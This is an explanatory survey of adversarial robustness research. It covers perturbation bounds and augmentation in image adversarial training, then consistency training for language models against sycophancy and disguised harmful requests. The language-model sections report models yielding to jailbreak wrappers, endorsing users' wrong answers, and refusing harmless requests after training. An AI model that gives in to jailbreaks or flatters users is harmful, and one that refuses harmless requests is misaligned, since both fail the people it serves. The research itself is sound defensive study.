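The table tests pixel attacks on upright images and rotations on images without pixel attacks. In use, a tilted photograph can also contain an adversarial perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with an attacker who has to divide a fixed allowance between the two. If the attacker spends a share $\beta$ on the rotation and shift, the limits are

$$30\beta \text{ degrees}, \qquad 3\beta \text{ pixels of shift}, \qquad (1 - \beta)\,\varepsilon \text{ for the pixel changes}.$$

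With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 4/255$, for example, the attacker can rotate the image by 15 degrees, shift it by 1.5 pixels and change each colour value by up to 2/255.

They applied this attack to networks that had trained on whichever change was more damaging for each image.

| Data and kinds of change | Attacker chooses one kind | Attacker divides the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel changes and rotations with shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
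| CIFAR-10, pixel changes and rotations with shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, two kinds of pixel change | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The attacker gained little by splitting the allowed perturbation between two kinds of pixel change, one limited by the largest single change and the other by the sum of all the changes. For a linear classifier, the effects of the two on the output add. If one attack at full size lowers the output by 10 and the other by 6, half of each lowers it by 8, which is less than the first attack achieves alone. Networks are roughly linear near an image, so the same reasoning approximately applies to them.

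Rotations and shifts don't add up in this way, because they change which pixels the classifier relies on. In the artificial task, a small shift can move the strong feature away from the position the classifier weights most, while leaving most of the allowance for reversing the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for linear classifiers in that task, the combination is stronger than either attack alone if the strong feature has the largest weight and all the weights are positive.

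A network can therefore pass separate tests for rotations and pixel changes and still fail when both occur together. The drops of 10 and 21 points also understate the risk when the full 30 degrees and 4/255 are allowed in the same image, because an attacker could then use every combination in the test and many larger ones. Accuracy could only be the same or lower.

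## Choosing the perturbation bound and the augmentations in adversarial training

Researchers usually take the pixel perturbation bound for adversarial training from a benchmark. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the bound is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. A shared bound makes results comparable, but it may allow changes that alter an image's true label. Two groups of researchers checked this by looking at altered images, one using digits and the other small photographs, and both found some whose true label had changed.

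### Where pixel distance and human judgement disagree

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with human judgement if, for any image, every image with the same true label is nearer than every image with a different label. Pixel distances are not aligned. For example, the researchers replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was too faint to notice.

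This disagreement means that a single bound can be both too small and too large for the same image. In a hypothetical image of a white digit on a black background, the smallest change that turns the digit into another one has size 0.3, so $\varepsilon^*(x) = 0.3$. Brightening the whole background by 0.5 leaves the digit readable. A training bound of 0.2 does not cover the brighter background, so the model may misclassify it, which is excessive sensitivity. A bound of 0.5 does cover it, but any bound that large also covers the change of 0.3 that creates a different digit. A model that satisfies this training objective then gives the old answer for the new digit, which is excessive invariance.

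A model trained with the small bound might still handle the brighter background, by luck or because another part of the training covers it, but a model that is robust over the large bound must be wrong about the new digit. This is a reason to keep the pixel bound small and add background brightness as a separate transformation. The argument rules out covering everything people ignore with a single pixel radius, but a transformation set with several kinds of change might still do so.

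Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a fully aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, ten labelled images, one from each class, would be enough to classify every other digit. A new 7 must be closer to the labelled 7 than to the other nine images, so a program could classify it by finding the nearest of the ten. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 when the classifier gives them the same class and 1 when it doesn't.

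The lemma concerns distances that are right about every pair of images. An engineer choosing a bound needs only a distance under which small changes rarely alter the label. Even an imperfect distance would allow a wider range of harmless changes if it followed human judgement more closely than the pixel norm does.

### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 random MNIST test digits to find out how often a digit's correct label can change within the standard bounds. For each digit, their program searched the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then moved every pixel of the test digit towards that other digit, by no more than the bound. The program used no classifier, so the same images could test any classifier. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image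 editor that enforced the bound.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. An altered digit counted as changed if at least 70% of its judges gave it the same new label. (Each altered image had roughly five judges on average, so a single vote could decide some cases.)

| Largest change to a pixel | Labels changed, altered by program | Labels changed, altered by hand |
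|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The label-preserving radius is therefore below 0.3 for at least a fifth of the digits. These percentages are lower limits, because a different change of the same size might succeed where an attempt failed. At 0.4 the person with the editor changed more than twice as many labels as the program did. When the program could change a few pixels by any amount, it changed 55% of the labels, typically by altering about 25 pixels.

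The next table compares two scores for three networks. The first is the usual robust accuracy, which keeps the original labels while an attack searches for errors. The second is how often the network agrees with people on the program's images, counting only images whose label had changed. Binary-ABS is a published defence that does not use adversarial training.

| Network | Usual score at 0.3 | Usual score at 0.4 | Agreement with new labels at 0.3 | Agreement with new labels at 0.4 |
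|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The two scores rank the networks in opposite orders at 0.3, where the undefended network has the worst usual score and the best agreement. The agreement figures at 0.3 come from only 21 images, so 33% is seven images. The pattern is the same at 0.4, with 37 images, and when the program changes a few pixels by any amount.

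Tramèr and colleagues also tested a defence whose developers had proved that it gives the original label to 87% of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that bound, it gave the original label 96 times but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about chance for ten classes. People had relabelled 37% of the first group and 88% of the second, so a network that never changed its answer would also score 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, which is the wrong result for the images that people relabelled.

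A smaller bound reduces the problem without removing it. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at bounds of up to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the bound grew. Even networks trained below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Robustness largely ends at the training bound, and a network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under an attack of size 0.3. The same network was still excessively invariant beyond its bound, agreeing with people less often than the undefended network did on images altered by 0.3 or more.

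### Overly robust features

A network whose prediction stays the same when an alteration changes the correct label can still score well on ordinary test digits, because of two properties of the data. The first is that MNIST has few images between its classes. Nearly all its pixels are close to black or white, so two different digits differ by almost 1 in at least one pixel, and with a bound of 0.4 no altered image can be within the bound of both. The same image therefore never appears in training under two labels, whereas this did happen with the rotated 6s and 9s. People still see some of the altered digits as a new class.

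The second property is that a tidy data set can contain features that predict the label and are very hard to change, but have little to do with what people look at. Tramèr and colleagues call these *overly robust* features and construct a task to illustrate them. In a version with numbers we chose, the first feature is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true label. The second feature is 1 or −1. Its sign matches the label only 50.5% of the time in the world at large, but 95% of the time in the data set, because whoever collected the data left out unusual cases.

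A classifier that uses only the second feature is right for 95% of the data set. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can never reverse the second feature, so the classifier's robust accuracy is also 95%. But the attacker can always reverse the first feature, which takes a change of just over 0.5, and this changes the true label without changing the classifier's answer. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be like the second feature. It helps to identify 8s in the data set, even after pixel changes of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

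If the designer knows that the second feature is irrelevant, augmentation can help by randomising it during training, which destroys its connection with the label and forces the classifier to use the first. Nobody has a list of the irrelevant features of real digits, so Tramèr and colleagues used small random rotations and shifts. They drew ten for each training image, searched for a damaging pixel change to each result, and trained on the most damaging of the ten altered images. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained on pixel changes alone, but those trained for large pixel bounds still agreed less often than an undefended network.

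Rotations and shifts also made large bounds harder to learn. At bounds of 0.25 and above, training converged only if the researchers started at 0.2 and raised the bound in small steps, and robust accuracy fell as the bound grew. This difficulty can be a sign that the bound allows changes that alter a digit's true label, since rotating and shifting the digits brings different classes closer together. But Tramèr and Boneh found that training for pixel changes and rotations together can also lower accuracy when every label is right, so people have to look at the images to tell which is the cause.

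### Photographs at 8/255

The digit experiment used changes about ten times as large as 8/255, so it is weak evidence about CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues collected some evidence on photographs from other research. A change of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 can gradually turn an image of one CIFAR-10 class into another. Some defences have aimed for robustness to changes of up to 32/255, which is evidently too wide a bound.

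Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the usual perturbation bound. They attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those images. The people also said how confident they were, and then labelled the unaltered versions. An altered image counted as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid.

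| Who answers | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| The network, with an average person answering where it failed | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The second row estimates human accuracy by assuming, without testing it, that people would correctly classify every image that the network did. Only three people served as human judges, all from the research group, and the researchers acknowledge the small number as a limitation.

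The attack did not cause every disagreement among the 727, because people found some of the photographs difficult even before they were altered. Based on the published figures, the judges were right about 64% of the time on the altered images and between 85% and 89% of the time on the same images unaltered. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the ones that fool a good network are probably harder than average.

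The invalid images also fall into two groups. In 39% of them, about 284 images or 2.8% of the test set, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network because the picture now looked like another class. The remaining images mostly looked like nothing in particular. Only the first group marks the end of the label-preserving radius, because the definition given at the start leaves out images that have merely become unreadable. The benchmark counts the network's answer on each image in the first group as an error, although most of the judges agreed with it.

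The true share of images that can change class within 8/255 may be higher, because the attack searched for the network's errors, not for changes of label. For the same reason, the study can't show whether networks trained at 8/255 are too invariant. Excessive invariance would appear in images that people relabel while the network keeps its answer. The digit experiment included such images, but here the judges saw only images on which the network had failed.

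Still, 8/255 seems to be close to the largest bound at which some CIFAR-10 images keep their original class, and this affects training as well as testing. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the weaker attack used in training, where the picture is still labeled "horse".

A useful audit of a pixel bound would compute the image changes by attacking an adversarially trained network, or move each image towards one from another class, as the digit experiment did. Bartoldson and colleagues report earlier findings that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on undefended ones. Adding random noise of the maximum size isn't enough, because people will hardly see it at 8/255.

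### A bound for each image

If some images change class within 8/255 and most don't, a single bound doesn't suit them all. In 2019, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed instance-adaptive adversarial training, which keeps a separate bound for each training image and adjusts it during training.

1. Search for an error at a slightly larger bound than the image's current one. If the search finds none, raise the bound.
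2. If it finds an error there, search at the current bound. If that search finds none, keep the bound.
3. If the second search also finds an error, lower the bound.

They reported higher accuracy on unaltered images and a small drop in robustness. Some drop is likely whenever the test applies the full bound to every image, because training now uses smaller bounds for some of them. If perturbations up to the full bound would change the true label of those images, part of the drop comes from a flaw in the test.

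Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step with the usual ten-step search takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step. Choosing a bound can require further searches.

A more serious weakness is that the method sets the bounds from the model's errors instead of people's judgements. If a network relies on an overly robust feature, such as the number of bright pixels in a digit, the search finds no errors at 0.3 or 0.4, so the program keeps raising the bound and the network becomes even more invariant. A clear photograph that the network has trouble classifying gets a small bound, although a person would still label it correctly under a larger perturbation. The method therefore adapts to what the network can learn, which may be why clean accuracy improves, but it doesn't find the label-preserving radius.

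People could set the bounds directly, but with five candidate bounds and three judges, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need 750,000 judgements, which would take about 1,040 hours at five seconds each. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that training could instead leave out invalid images. Checking only the most doubtful-looking images would take far less time. Training could also use a narrower bound for a few fragile classes, as long as someone checks the neighbouring classes for new errors.

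### Robust overfitting

Augmentation can also reduce *robust overfitting*, a problem in adversarial training where accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to it in 2020. Robey gives a typical example, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step search. Its robust test accuracy jumped after the first cut in the learning rate, at 100 epochs, and then declined as training continued.

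One remedy is to stop training early. A widely used recipe is to set aside 1,024 training images, attack them after every epoch and keep the version of the network that does best on them. This limits the damage, but the network can't benefit from longer training.

More varied training images should help too, because a network can't memorise the worst perturbations of images that keep changing. Work from 2020 concluded that augmentation does not prevent robust overfitting, but *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion by removing the standard augmentations one at a time. Each removal lowered robustness and made the overfitting worse. With no augmentation, robust test accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training. More varied augmentations than the standard ones reduced the overfitting further and raised the best accuracy reached during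 training.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that the benefit depends on combining augmentation with weight averaging. Alongside the parameters $\theta$ that training adjusts, the program keeps a running average

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau \bar\theta + (1 - \tau)\,\theta,$$

and uses $\bar\theta$ for the final network. With $\tau = 0.995$, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. With this combination, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8/255 without any external data, nearly three points above the previous best.

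The augmentations that worked best combine parts of different images, as CutMix does, even though Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that CutMix by itself makes networks easier to attack. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training already deals with damaging pixel changes, so the augmentation only has to supply variety. An augmentation that gives no protection by itself can still be useful in adversarial training, so experiments without adversarial training are a poor way to choose one.

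### How varied and how hard

*AugMax* (2021), which deals with changes such as noise and blur, found that the *diversity* and *hardness* of augmented images are complementary. Composing several random transformations makes the images more diverse, while choosing the transformations that most often cause errors makes them harder.

Li and Spratling (2023) studied how the diversity and hardness of augmentations affect adversarial training. According to the summary in *AROID* (2023), they found that increasing either one reduces robust overfitting. But if the images become harder than the network can fit, accuracy falls, and robustness can fall too, even though overfitting decreases. *AROID* therefore trains a second network to choose augmentations for each image, aiming for high diversity and moderate hardness.

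Reducing overfitting is thus not a sufficient reason to widen a range. If a network's accuracy under attack is 90% on training images and 50% on validation images, it is memorising, and more diverse augmentation may help. If the figures are 55% and 50%, there is little overfitting left to remove. Harder images will then mostly lower both figures, and it is better to try a larger network or a narrower range.

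A diverse mixture of transformations can improve robustness even when the individual transformations don't. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) restricted RandAugment to one transformation at a time on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Only contrast changes improved robustness by themselves, while Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize made it clearly worse. Yet including those three in the full mixture improved robustness, so keeping only the transformations that helped by themselves would have discarded useful ones. This result comes from unbalanced classes and may not hold to the same degree when every class has enough images.

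*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) explains the failure of strong augmentations differently. Strongly altered images differ so much from ordinary ones that the network is in effect learning from two data sources. The paper therefore trains the network on simply augmented and strongly augmented images together, so that it still fits the kind of image it will be tested on. Invariance-constrained learning keeps original images in the mixture for much the same reason.

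Augmentations can also account for part of an improvement that a paper attributes to something else. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), which tests defences at bounds of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, adds AutoAugment to its own method on CIFAR-100. To make the comparison fairer, it also reports the strongest rival method with AutoAugment.

None of these experiments tested whether people still give an image the same label after the augmentation and the pixel change are combined. An augmented copy can have a smaller label-preserving radius than the original. Suppose a bird's bill is 40 steps brighter than its head, and this difference identifies the species. A pixel bound of 8/255 lets an attacker darken the bill by 8 steps and brighten the head by 8, which leaves a difference of 24. If the pipeline first halves the contrast, the difference is 20 steps before the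 attack and only 4 after it. The contrast range and the pixel bound may each have passed a label audit separately. The audit for adversarial training should therefore apply the strongest augmentation and then a damaging pixel change.

### Generated images and the leading results

The largest recent gains have come from adding new images to the training set rather than altering existing ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the paper by Rebuffi and colleagues, added images from generative models and reached 64.20%, about four points more than the best result with augmentation alone. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) describes adversarial training on images from diffusion models as the state of the art. Its experiments use 1 to 50 million generated images for CIFAR-10, which has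 50,000 real training images, and 4 million for ImageNet.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with different shares of generated images and attacked it with a 40-step search.

| Share of generated images in training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
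|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 77.2% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 73.6% | 94.4% |

Training on generated images raised accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial images by about 17 points. The gain is probably smaller for convolutional networks, because transformers need more data and the transformer tested here did poorly on unaltered images when trained only on real ones. With enough generated images, including the real ones made little difference.

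Training on generated images also assumes that their labels are correct. An image generated for the class "horse" is labeled "horse", whatever it actually shows. Millions of images are too many to check by hand, but checking a few hundred from each class would give a reasonable estimate of how many labels are wrong.

The highest reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are now close together.

| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Training images |
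|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million different generated images, plus one real image for every seven generated |
| Large vision transformer, 2025 | 74.97% | 95.76% | Generated and real images, mixed 8 to 2 |
| Convolutional network with an added filter, 2024 | 75.28% | 93.6% | As in the first row |

Bartoldson and colleagues showed the first network to their judges. The second is from Wu and colleagues, who ran the test themselves. The third leads RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed that leaderboard in July 2026 and found no model newer than 2024. The leaderboard's best results for harder data sets were 44.78% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255.

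The third network shows why small differences at the top need care. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter before each activation function of the first network, without retraining it. The filter replaces a feature with its average over the training set whenever the two are close. If the average is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.1, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. Small perturbations within that range have no effect, but the gradient there is also zero, which can mislead attacks that follow the gradient. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, which reduces this concern. An attack designed for the filter, such as one that computes gradients on the network with the filter removed, would be a stronger check on the 1.6-point gain.

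Robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, Bunzel found published results for the same architecture with ordinary training. The robust versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average. The loss was 4.0 points for nine networks trained with a Euclidean bound of 0.5. That bound allows a much smaller change, since altering every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.7. On CIFAR-100 the average loss at 8/255 was 14.0 points. These averages are approximate because the ordinary results come from many publications and training recipes, but an engineer who widens the bound should expect lower accuracy on unaltered images.

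More computation will not easily raise the scores much further. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of networks with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E.$$

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. With perfect generated images, it corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack, close to the estimate for people. A second formula that also fits the data gives a limit of about 87%, so the close match with people may be partly luck. Both limits are extrapolated far beyond any network that exists. The researchers estimate that reaching human accuracy would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of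 times what their best network used. Removing the 727 invalid images from the test raises that network's score by 5.8 points, more than three times the gain from the added filter.

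## Prompt transformations in language models

A language model asked whether 2 + 2 is 5 or 4 picks 4, but some models switch to 5 if the user first mentions liking that option. This is excessive sensitivity, because the remark has no bearing on arithmetic. An image classifier makes the same error when a slight tilt changes its answer. In language models, researchers call this error sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. A model that picks 5 with or without the remark is wrong but not sycophantic.

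For text, the transformation set consists of pairs that match a plain prompt with the same prompt plus a *cue*, such as the user's preferred answer, that should not affect the reply. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance because it breaks the condition $f(gx) = f(x)$, where $g$ adds the user's opinion. The two replies only need to mean the same thing, since a model can word a correct answer in many ways. Training on such pairs is called consistency training, and it resembles the penalties on output differences used with image models.

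### Copying the answer to the plain prompt

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts these probabilities. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses this method.

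1. Write a version of each plain prompt $x$ that includes a cue, $\tilde x$.
2. Before training starts, run the model on $x$ and save its reply $y$.
3. Train the model for one pass through the data to give the reply $y$ to the prompt $\tilde x$.

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the tokens of the saved reply:

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x).$$

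When prompts are transformed, the language model supplies the target response, whereas the label copied in image augmentation usually came from a person. This avoids writing answers by hand, and the targets stay current as the model changes. Replies saved from an older model may be worse than what the current one can produce, or may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed.

### Matching activations

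Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training, or ACT, which compares the model's internal state on the two prompts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, a long list of numbers called the residual stream represents the token in its context. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}$ be that list at token $t$ after layer $l$, and let $\theta_0$ be the parameters before training. The loss is

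$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l} \left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x) \right\|^2,$$

an average over all layers and all matched tokens. The second term is a fixed target, so training moves only the activations for the prompt with the cue.

The program matches only the longest ending that the two prompts share. This ending includes the whole question if the user's remark comes first, but almost nothing if the remark comes last. Tokens before the remark would add nothing to the loss at the start of training, because the model processes text from left to right and its activations there are already identical. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match all positions, but training became unstable.

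An experiment before any training tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model was given prompts with a cue suggesting a wrong answer, and its activations were overwritten with those from the same prompts without the cue. It then avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting only one layer gave 65%, which is why ACT matches activations at all layers.

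### Results for sycophancy

The training prompts combined questions from three collections of science and reasoning problems with a user's preference for a wrong answer. The test used MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. In the table, "resists" is how often the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and "accuracy" is its score on the same questions without the suggestion.

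| Model | Resists, untrained | Resists, BCT | Resists, ACT | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, BCT | Accuracy, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

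The Gemma models gained 10 to 15 points, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points in any row. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model and already the most resistant, gained little. The source of the saved replies mattered more for Gemini than the choice between BCT and ACT. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

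### Refusals, and the harmless requests that suffer

The same method can teach a model to keep refusing a harmful request when someone surrounds it with text meant to bypass the refusal. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. They tested the models on two sets of disguised harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

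| Model and training | Harmful, ClearHarm, answered | Harmful, WildguardTest, answered | Harmless, XSTest, answered | Harmless, WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
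| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

BCT prevented far more harmful answers, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column. The two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 requests, so the drop on XSTest could be due to chance, but the drop on WildJailbreak is too large to be. Another language model judged the replies. On a sample weighted towards difficult cases, the researchers agreed with it 91% of the time about harmful answers and 79% about refusals.

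The training data may explain why the model stopped answering some harmless requests. Every saved reply was a refusal, so a model could lower its loss by ignoring the disguise on a harmful request or by refusing any request that looks disguised. Only harmless requests in similar wording can separate these two behaviors. Developers normally mix such requests into safety training. Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding them would solve the problem.

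### Correcting the model's own replies

BCT saves its replies once, before training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write a new reply to the prompt with the cue at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, then scores the same reply as if it were answering the plain prompt. For each token the program computes

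$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Suppose the model gives the letter B a probability of 60% after a cue that favours B, while the teacher gives it 15%. Then $\delta_t$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and training makes B less likely. When $\delta_t$ is negative, training makes the token more likely. The average of $\delta_t$ over the model's own replies is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the penalty for image models also uses.

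BCT trains the model on saved replies to plain prompts. These replies rarely start to argue for the user's wrong answer, so the model gets little practice in recovering from such an argument. The on-policy method corrects the model whenever it starts to write one.

Han and colleagues trained three open models on 14,222 pairs of questions and tested them on 6,000 others. Before this training, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. That fell to 11.2% after offline training and 8.1% after on-policy training. Models sometimes pick the same wrong answer without any cue. Subtracting those cases leaves 1% to 3% after on-policy training, so most of the 8.1% is ordinary error.

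They also trained a separate language model to attack each defended model. Its attacks on harmful requests it had not practised on succeeded about 97% of the time against undefended models, about 5% against BCT and almost never against on-policy training. (The paper's abstract is harsher on BCT and says that it resisted 87% of attacks on average, where the detailed results imply 95%.)

Offline training damaged other abilities much more than on-policy training did. After offline training against sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, lost 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the on-policy version stayed within about 7 points of the original. Irpan and colleagues found no comparable loss with BCT, so the loss isn't inevitable and may depend on the model or the training settings. On-policy training takes more computation because the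 model has to write new replies throughout.

Sometimes the longer prompt produces the better answer. In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, for example that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and trained the model to answer a recipe request as if it had also received the fact. This worked better than offline training on two of three models. A designer can therefore take the labels from whichever prompt in a pair produces the better reply.

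### Attention and intermediate layers

ACT matches the residual stream, but training can also match other internal quantities. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduce two methods that do this in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. The first compares attention weights. When a model processes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, which determines where information comes from. The loss compares these weights on the plain prompt and the prompt with the cue, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second method compares states inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately between attention steps. Its loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two states. Both methods make these comparisons only on the text that the prompts share.

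On held-out questions, averaged over five models, attention matching left 1.9% of the original bias towards the user's answer and feed-forward matching left 19%, both less than BCT. ACT did best on MMLU questions, where it left 3%. These rankings are fragile, since Irpan and colleagues found ACT and BCT about equal.

None of the internal methods worked against attacks that interfere with the reply instead of the prompt. The shared prompt tokens come before the interference, so their internal states already match and the loss has almost nothing to correct. BCT stopped these attacks completely because it trains on the reply.

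Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of pair affects others. Besides sycophancy and harmful requests, they studied "frustration", the distressed-sounding replies that Gemma models write after a user rejects their answers many times. A judge model scored these replies from 0 to 10. The results are for Gemma 3 27B.

| Training | Remaining sycophancy (untrained = 1) | Disguised harmful requests answered | Frustration |
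|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Feed-forward matching on sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| BCT on refusals | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training the model to stay calm under rejection made it answer far more harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is appropriate with an impatient user but not when the request is dangerous. Training on refusals reduced sycophancy by more than half but didn't lower the share of harmful requests the model answered in this test. The table covers only one model, but it shows that training on a set of prompt pairs can change behaviour far outside that set.

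### What takes the place of a radius

Rotations can be measured by angle and pixel changes by a norm, but text has no agreed distance that indicates when an answer should change. Adding "in base 3" to a question about 2 + 2 changes the correct answer to 11, whereas adding a full page about the user's favourite numbers leaves it at 4. A designer therefore has to describe the set of prompt transformations in other ways, such as by the kinds of cue it includes, where they appear in the prompt and how strongly they influence the model.

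Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested how far the training carries over along these lines. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 questions with one kind of cue, a suggested answer placed before the question. They compared BCT, ACT and attention matching with a fourth method, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which compares how often the model gives the suggested letter with and without the cue. If those rates are $\hat p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$, each sampled answer earns the reward

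$$-(\hat p - p_{\text{ref}})(a - \hat p),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is the suggested letter and 0 otherwise. With rates of 60% and 20%, choosing the suggested letter earns −0.16 and any other answer earns 0.24, so the model learns to choose it less often.

All four methods reduced the influence of the cue used in training. On Gemma, BCT and rate matching removed at least three quarters of it, and the other two removed about half. The reduction was smaller for five other kinds of cue, such as an earlier reply in which the model gave the wrong letter. On Llama, BCT hardly changed the response to those cues.

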